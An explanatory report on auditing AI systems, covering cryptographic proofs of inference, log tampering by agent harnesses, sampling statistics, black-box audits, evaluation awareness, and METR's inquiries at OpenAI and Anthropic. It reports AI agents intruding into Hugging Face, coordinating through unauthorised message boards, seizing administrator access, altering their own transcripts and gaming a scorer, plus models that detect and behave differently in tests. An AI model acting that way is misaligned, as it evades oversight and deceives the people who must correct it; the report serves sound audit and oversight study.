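| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No | Solberg |
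| FlashProve | 401 billion, about 16 billion of them in use for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes | Solberg |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. If the benefits agency used a model of that size to read its 200,000 yearly claims, at 4,096 tokens each, the proofs would cost about $12,800 a year and keep one graphics processor busy for seven months. The company would probably refuse to provide them, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, a tenth of what the agency would need each year, would reveal a secret model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but the same commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial language-model services, removes that limit by hiding the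 weights afresh in every proof.

An overseer needs to know exactly what these proofs cover. Sable covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and on one test that version's most likely next token differed from the original's at about 14 per cent of positions. The proof is evidence about the agency's decisions only if the agency runs that version. FlashProve's default proof checks a single token, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.

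Overseers usually want to know about a model's overall behaviour as well as individual outputs. *ZK-SR117* (2026) demonstrates a fairness audit on real American mortgage applications from 2022. It calculates the difference in approval rates between groups over 32,768 applications, in 32 batches that each take under four seconds to prove. The result was within 0.0029 of the true value, and random selection of the applications stops the bank from choosing flattering ones. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose a test for a committed language model. Proving the result took 41 to 59 seconds and checking it took under half a second, though these times are for synthetic inputs. A fraud-scoring model is usually far smaller than a language model, so the computation needed for the proofs would be a minor obstacle for the benefits agency.

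A greater danger is that the company knows the test in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind. They constructed training data so that a model honestly trained on it would pass that particular audit, without breaking the cryptography. Simple statistical tests did not detect the manipulation. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws test cases that the company has never seen.

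### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the agency had used all of these methods on claim 118204. It would have committed to model 3.2 and the threshold of 80, logged the payroll entry in a Merkle tree, and proved that the score was 83. Every check would pass even though the bakery wages belonged to another woman. The proof shows that the model received a certain input, not that the input was true.

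A proof also does not show that the committed rule was a good one, since an agency can apply an unfair rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues acknowledged that checking software against its specification does not establish whether the specification is lawful or sensible. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools cannot by themselves prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code. If the agency's past investigations concentrated on one district, a model trained on them may also concentrate on that district, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the agency applied the same model to everyone.

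An event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the tree. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with two possible histories. In one, the agency stops 3,000 payments lawfully and logs them all. In the other, it also stops one more unlawfully and logs nothing about it. The log, hashes, root, signatures and outside copies of the root are identical in both histories, so the auditor cannot use them to tell which one happened. She can therefore never confirm from the agency's own records that every stopped payment was lawful, but she can prove that not all were if the log contains even one unlawful decision.

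*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied harnesses, the programs that pass messages between an AI agent's model and its tools and also write the agent's log. The researchers altered one harness so that it left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 false logs. They also found that a widely used harness, running as released, dropped some of the model's tool requests from its log in 19 of 28 runs. When the researchers altered one item in a log, the most discerning AI reader noticed about half the time, and panels of human readers noticed in 37 per cent of cases. The 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's agents also received incomplete and altered transcripts.

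### Comparing the log with what others recorded

Dai and colleagues then added a second record that the harness could not write to. It captured every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file that changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 false logs. Anything that appeared only in the second record had been left out of the harness's log, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log had been invented or altered. In a later test, with the rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions raised no false alarms on 84 genuine logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

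A benefits agency already leaves traces in other people's files. An auditor could use these:

| Outside trace | Who keeps it | What a mismatch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to claimants | The bank | Payments that stopped without a decision record |
| Invoices, if the company charges per score | The company | Claims that the agency scored and did not log |
| Letters asking for documents | A postal contractor | Investigations missing from the log, or logged investigations that never took place |
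| Complaints and appeals | An ombudsman or tribunal | Decisions that claimants describe differently from the agency |

Suppose the log contains 3,000 stopped payments and the bank's data show 3,040. Some of the other 40 claimants may have died or found work, but the auditor now has 40 names to ask about. She should also start from the log and look for the matching bank entries, in case the agency invented decisions to make its savings look larger. A complaint is good evidence that something happened, but many claimants never complain, so she can't infer much from a lack of complaints. A list of letters is of little use if the agency prints and posts them itself.

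An overseer who finds a mismatch may also be unable to tell who did what. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a firm's mail system shows four emails from an AI agent's account, but the agent's log, which is correctly signed and hashed, shows only three. The unlogged email may have come from the agent or from an employee using the same account, and the auditor cannot tell which without another record. Zhao advises operators to send consequential actions through a system that the agent does not control and that keeps a second record.

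### How many records to check

Tracing a record through banks and post rooms takes time, so auditors check a sample. Suppose a fraction f of the records are false, and the auditor picks k at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of being sound, and the chance that all k are sound is (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of records are false and an auditor checks 300 at random, her chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. At five minutes each, the checks take 25 hours. A sample of 300 works almost as well for a million records as for 10,000. If only one record in 1,000 is false, she has to check about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

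The formula assumes that she recognises every false record she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 300 records falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent or more would probably show up in a sample of 300, but a clean sample doesn't prove that the log has no false records.

Where the auditor samples can matter more than how many records she checks. Suppose the agency has falsified 30 records, all about stopped payments. A sample of 300 from all 200,000 claims has about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 300 from the 3,000 stopped payments has about a 95 per cent chance. To find missing records, the auditor has to sample from the bank's list and ask the agency for the record behind each stopped payment, because records missing from the agency's log can't appear in a sample drawn from it.

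The agency must also give the auditor its root before she draws the sample. If she announces her 300 case numbers first, the agency can correct those 300 files and leave the rest alone. If she already has the root, she can name the cases and ask for an inclusion proof with each one, and any record the agency changed after giving her the root will fail the check.

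## What can an auditor find out from inputs and outputs alone?

Suppose the state auditor trusts the agency's log. She still has to find out whether the fraud model treats claimants properly, and the company won't let her examine the model's weights. With black-box access, she can send the model made-up claims and read the scores. If the agency also gives her its decision records, she can see how the model scored real people.

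### Changing one fact at a time

In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in one fact and compares the outputs. She might copy a real claim that scored 74, change the claimant from a citizen to a foreign national, and get a score of 86. Nothing else changed, so nationality caused the difference, and the higher score would have led to an investigation. The scoring model gives the same claim the same score every time, so a single pair proves this. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the auditor would have to submit each version many times.

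One pair doesn't show how often nationality matters, so the auditor could run 1,000 real claims in both versions. Suppose 60 of them cross the threshold of 80 only in the foreign version and 5 only in the citizen version, while the other 935 get the same result either way. If nationality made no difference overall, the 65 claims would split roughly evenly, and a split of 60 to 5 would almost never happen by chance.

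Paired tests can miss discrimination that occurs through other attributes. If the model relies on postcodes, and most foreign nationals live in a few districts, changing only the nationality won't change the score, even though the model flags foreign nationals more often. The auditor could also change the postcode, name and place of birth, but then she wouldn't know which change affected the score, and some of her made-up claimants would be unlike any real applicant.

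### Comparing how groups fare

Comparing a model's real decisions across groups shows the combined effect of everything the model uses. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires audits of this general kind. The main statistical question is whether a gap between two groups could be due to chance in which cases the auditor saw.

Suppose an agency approves 60 per cent of applicants in one group and 50 per cent in another. The margin of error on the gap of 10 points is:

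1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The factor 1.96 gives 95 per cent confidence, which means that about 95 of every 100 samples would produce an interval containing the true gap. With 100 cases per group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0024 + 0.0025), or about 14 points, so the true gap could be as large as 24 points, but it could also be zero or slightly in the other direction. With 1,000 cases per group, the margin falls to about 4 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the observed gap. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

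The smaller group limits the precision. If the auditor has only 100 cases from the group with the 50 per cent rate, the margin stays at about 10 points however many cases she has from the other group. Both groups are large at the benefits agency, which flags 10 per cent of 20,000 foreign claimants and 4.4 per cent of 180,000 citizens. The gap is 5.6 points, with a margin of only 0.4 points.

A gap that chance can't explain may still have a legitimate cause. The auditor can compare foreign nationals and citizens with similar incomes and households to see how much of the gap remains. She has to choose these factors carefully, because comparing only people in the same postcode would hide any discrimination that works through postcodes. If she makes twenty separate comparisons at 95 per cent confidence, she has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so she should choose her comparisons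 beforehand or check a surprising result against the next year's data.

The log shows which claims the model flagged, but not whether each flag was correct. To find out, the auditor can draw a random sample of flagged claims and investigate them from scratch. She also needs a sample of claims that the model passed, because only those can show how much fraud it misses and in which groups.

### Ruling out rare failures

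Auditors often want to show that a system almost never fails. By the formula given earlier for sampling records, a system that fails on a fraction 3/n of tests has about a 5 per cent chance of passing n independent tests in a row. An auditor who sees no failures in n such tests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and at the benefits agency even that rate would mean 20 mishandled claims a year. A computer can score 30,000 claims quickly, but a person who spent five minutes judging each result would need 2,500 hours. Software can do the judging, but if it detects only half of the failures, the auditor needs 60,000 tests to support the same conclusion.

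The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand small variations on one claim don't count as 30,000 independent tests. Random testing is also nearly useless for finding a backdoor, which is a behavior someone has planted in a model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. For example, a model might clear every claim that contains a certain misspelling, and the auditor would probably never submit a claim with that misspelling.

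### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that testing only inputs and outputs doesn't amount to a rigorous audit, for five reasons. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can't study its components separately, for example to learn whether a chatbot refuses a request because of the model or because of a filter in front of it. Results depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the questions can patch those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based on these tests often identify the wrong cause. Finding a failure also gives little guidance on how to repair it.

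An auditor with the weights, by contrast, can calculate which change to an input would push the model hardest towards a failure. She can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, while white-box access also lets her test whether the user's politics are detectable anywhere in the activations. If she can't detect them, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander than finding no pandering in the conversations, though a better detector might still have found them.

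In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician and professional algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil rejects all five reasons. She uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated actual people, so she doesn't guess at inputs. She accepts that black-box audits don't locate or repair faults, but says that this isn't an auditor's job, because an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. She thinks most explanations of algorithms are nonsense, and she doesn't mind what a model's reasoning looks like if its results consistently pass a good set of discrimination tests.

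Her argument works well for the fraud model, which makes the same kind of decision 200,000 times a year about people whose outcomes the agency records. It works less well for a system whose worst failure hasn't happened yet, because historical data can't include that failure. Her method also needs more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because it relies on deployment records of how the system treated real people, which they class as outside-the-box access. An auditor who could only submit made-up claims couldn't carry out the audit O'Neil describes.

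Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system and lets an auditor test situations that haven't yet arisen. They leave open which audits need more.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors who differed in their access to the model, their data (the number of queries) and their compute. For each audit task, they trained a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and produces a verdict. They measured compute by the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. The lowest level of access was the model's final answer. Higher levels added its raw score or word probabilities, and then the activations of its layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran every combination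 of access, data and compute 64 times with different random choices.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Detect answers that belong to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access |
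| Detect lies by a language model | Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one layer |

For the fairness task, the researchers trained classifiers on artificial data, rewarding a gap between the groups in some and penalising it in others. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, where 0.10 is 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to measure it. Larger probes may have helped partly because the probe had to learn how to estimate a gap, whereas an auditor with plenty of cases can subtract one average from the other.

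In the second task, a dishonest developer was asked about one input but returned the model's answer to another. The developer chose a similar input on which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With predictions alone, the probes stayed at about 0.5 no matter how much data or compute they had. On average, adding the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, adding the layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05. Adding the middle layer made almost no difference. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

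At the benefits agency, an auditor who sees only "refer" or "do not refer" likewise could not tell whether the answer belonged to the claim she submitted. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier would solve this without showing her the model's internals, because each proof ties an output to its input.

For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts in which a system prompt had told a language model to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not that instruction. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could not fully replace that access. With no layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one layer and 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98. From the text alone, the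 probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule about access that suits one model may not suit another.

These detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, or changing an answer under pressure. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for answers changed under pressure it fell to about chance on Llama and Mistral. More training data generally made results on the new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes overfit to the lies in that data. An auditor should therefore not treat a lie detector's high score on familiar kinds of lie as evidence that it will catch unfamiliar ones.

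Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together, and that a company unwilling to open its model might sometimes offer more queries instead. That trade could work well for a fairness audit, but it would work poorly where the auditor suspects the company of swapping answers. The experiments covered only three tasks, two of them on very small models, and a better probe might achieve more with the same resources.

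### Passing the test and behaving otherwise

According to Cen and Alur, one advantage of black-box audits is that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if the system, or the company running it, can distinguish an audit from ordinary use.

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software, known as a defeat device, that used signs such as steering movements, speed and air pressure to detect laboratory emissions tests. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy without reading any code, by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted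 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

An AI company could do something similar by recognising the auditor's account and sending her requests to a better-behaved model. Most research on such switches concerns companies that overcharge their customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that advertises a large model and serves a smaller one from the same family. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) discusses a provider that does this for only a fraction of requests, which is harder to detect.

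### Models that recognise tests

A language model may recognise a test without anyone having intended it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect theirs. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each family of closed models the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be told apart from real ones by the activations of all six models it examined. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no ability to recognise tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

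A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise did. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong.

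Other evidence suggests that the effect is larger in the newest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one test, but in 7 per cent after the experimenter added a line saying that the test measured agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version of the model. The author calls the result tentative, and because the line also hinted at the purpose of the test, the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's findings.

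Anthropic's own audits looked inside the model for signs that it was aware of being tested. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company reported that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company barely estimated whether the awareness made the model look better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the test.

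The agency's fraud model is too simple to recognise a test by itself, so the auditor mainly has to worry about what the company and the agency do. If the agency uses a language-model agent for its investigations, she also has to consider how that agent behaves.

### Testing without warning and on real cases

The simplest precaution is not to announce the test. An auditor can send requests that look like those of real users, from ordinary accounts and at ordinary times. This is difficult at the benefits agency, because a made-up claimant does not appear in the payroll register and a clerk might notice.

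Testers can also make it harder for language models to recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute copied the tools and message formats of a real coding assistant. When the simulated assistant performed ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell its transcripts from real ones; the best was right 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They still recognised scenarios that offered them a chance to sabotage safety research, probably because such tasks are suspicious in themselves. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

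Sampling from live use removes the problem for decisions the system has already made. The auditor chooses which claims to examine only after the agency has logged a week of scores and given her the root. Neither the company nor the model could have treated those claims differently, because nobody knew she would pick them. The method shows how the system treated real claimants, but not how it would handle a situation that hasn't arisen.

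An unreleased model has no live decisions to sample, so OpenAI has tried testing new models on old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies to forecast the rate after release. Where a rate later changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 92 per cent of comparable cases, compared with 54 per cent for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. The models showed signs of treating a replayed conversation as a test about as often as they did in real use.

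The forecasts were less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. They underestimated one kind of cheating by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2, mainly because the replay did not reproduce the real working environment closely enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* notes that replay also works poorly for failures that occur once in tens of millions of conversations. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million replies without a failure.

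OpenAI acknowledges that AI companies usually cannot share private conversations with outside auditors. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got weaker but still useful forecasts. A state auditor with legal power to demand records would not need this public substitute.

The auditor also needs to know that the model she tested is the one in use. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a statistical check that needs only 200 ordinary replies. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply is, given what that model would normally write. She then adjusts for harmless differences in settings, which affect all the replies together, and counts the replies that are still very surprising. Too many such replies suggest that another model wrote some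 of the 200.

The requests cost less than 16 cents per check. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When a different model wrote a tenth of the replies, the method detected the switch at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But under ordinary user settings it almost never detected one older version of the advertised model, even when that version wrote a quarter of the replies. The check covers only the replies the auditor receives, so she has to send her requests from accounts that the company doesn't recognise.

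She can't use this method on the fraud model because she would need her own copy of the weights. The company would instead have to use cryptographic commitments and proofs to show that the model she tested also produced the agency's logged scores.

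## How does outside inspection work when the company sets the terms?

The state auditor can learn from testing how the fraud model scores claims, but not whether the company knew about a fault before she found it. To find that out, she has to read documents and question staff. Unless a law or a contract entitles her to do so, the company decides what she sees.

### What inspectors do besides testing

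An inspector often starts from a company's claim and looks for the evidence that should exist if the claim is true. Suppose the company says that it compares results for citizens and foreign nationals before releasing each version of the model. The inspector asks for the results for version 3.2, the release checklist and the engineers' messages from the week of the release. She reruns the comparison to see whether she gets the same figures. She then interviews the engineer who ran it and the manager who signed the checklist separately, and asks each what would have happened if the results had been bad. If the results file dates from a week after the release, either the check came too late or someone replaced the original file, and she can ask which.

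Brundage and colleagues describe similar work in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, read its records of decisions and of problems that staff escalated, and interview people in several departments to learn how far practice departs from policy. All of this requires the cooperation of the company, which can limit what the auditors ask, which dates they cover, which files they see and what they publish. Each limit affects what their findings can prove.

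### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let in three outside researchers. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. The third came from Redwood Research, a safety research group, and worked under contract to METR. California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but these researchers came by agreement with OpenAI and had no legal power to demand anything.

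METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the researchers' work at OpenAI. They spent six days on the company's premises between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work and say whether an important redaction remained unexplained.

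The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question, which was fair, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much the agents compromised, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The inquiry therefore covered the agents' conduct and almost nothing about OpenAI's governance. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI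 discovering that its models were responsible. A parliamentary committee would probably start by asking why it took so long, but the researchers had no mandate to find out.

### The evidence OpenAI supplied

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested data and OpenAI's staff retrieved it. The first batch contained about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. The researchers raised questions about the selection in their first draft and about its completeness in their second, and OpenAI invited them back each time. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had found these with a simple search for the online message board that the agents had set up to communicate.

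The researchers checked whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from a copy of the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but the dataset captured only a little over 90 per cent of it because most transcripts had small gaps. This check is similar to comparing the benefits agency's log with the bank's payments, but it is weaker because OpenAI supplied both records. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the computers that held it and could have deleted messages. The researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

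The agents had also altered some of the transcripts. In at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent, an agent had run one command while the transcript showed another. One transcript shows a command to print the word "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". Every alteration the researchers found was a small, obvious experiment, but they acknowledged that they might have missed subtler ones.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the researchers could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The researchers could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't test how the model would behave in the same situation with one fact changed.

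Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. They had AI assistants do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered the other 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The assistants wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers tried to spot-check. One assistant missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

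### What the inquiry established

The inquiry still answered questions that outsiders could not have answered from public information. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also corrected the public explanation of the agents' purpose. The transcripts indicated that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym, as The Decoder had reported in July. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. They had already found another way to produce the right answer and wanted to make it look legitimate to a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

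An auditor with black-box access might have detected the intrusion, but she would not have seen this reasoning. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the researchers could compare two sets of data. Their account of the agents' motives depends more on which passages the AI assistants selected for them, and they warned that it might be too charitable.

OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. OpenAI said it did both to protect its intellectual property. According to the researchers, it redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also said that the transcripts it gave the researchers were unredacted, and they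 noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI published its own report on the incident, based partly on the inquiry, but the researchers did not see that report beforehand or check its claims.

### Objections to the inquiry

Some readers objected that OpenAI had chosen the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. They thought the researchers should have asked for earlier records of how the agents began to coordinate, and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the relevant system that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

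The published timeline resolves part of the objection, since both the main message board and the attack began within those dates. But OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and explaining how that behaviour began would require those training records. If the researchers had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, but by staying they risked lending their reputation to an inquiry that could not find the cause. They did list what the agreement excluded.

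The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they said this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right to return would not have to worry about being invited again.

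The United States Senate also depended on what OpenAI chose to share. A subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September about AI agent attacks, and its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The president of METR, which had inspected OpenAI, did appear. He told the senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

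### The access METR wants

METR had published a proposal for such investigations in July, just before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder describes it, with the access the researchers got.

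| Access METR asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
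| For the most thorough inquiries, retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears | Nothing, for the same reason |

A full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. METR accepts that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI. The last two items matter most for preventing a repeat, because they could show whether training had rewarded the behaviour. But they require a company to reveal how it trains its models, which is some of its most valuable information.

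### Redacted evidence at Anthropic

METR's next large inspection lasted longer and covered a single subject, how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that the models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

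Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also noted that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders who can't see that evidence can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

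Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers at OpenAI, had argued against this kind of outcome six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' scientific judgement. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly one. She thought the OpenAI report came fairly close to this standard, although it left out the team's code and its instructions to the AI assistants. The Anthropic assessment did much worse by the same standard, even though METR had more time and broader access.

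Access to private documents was still useful, because METR could compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher factor plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

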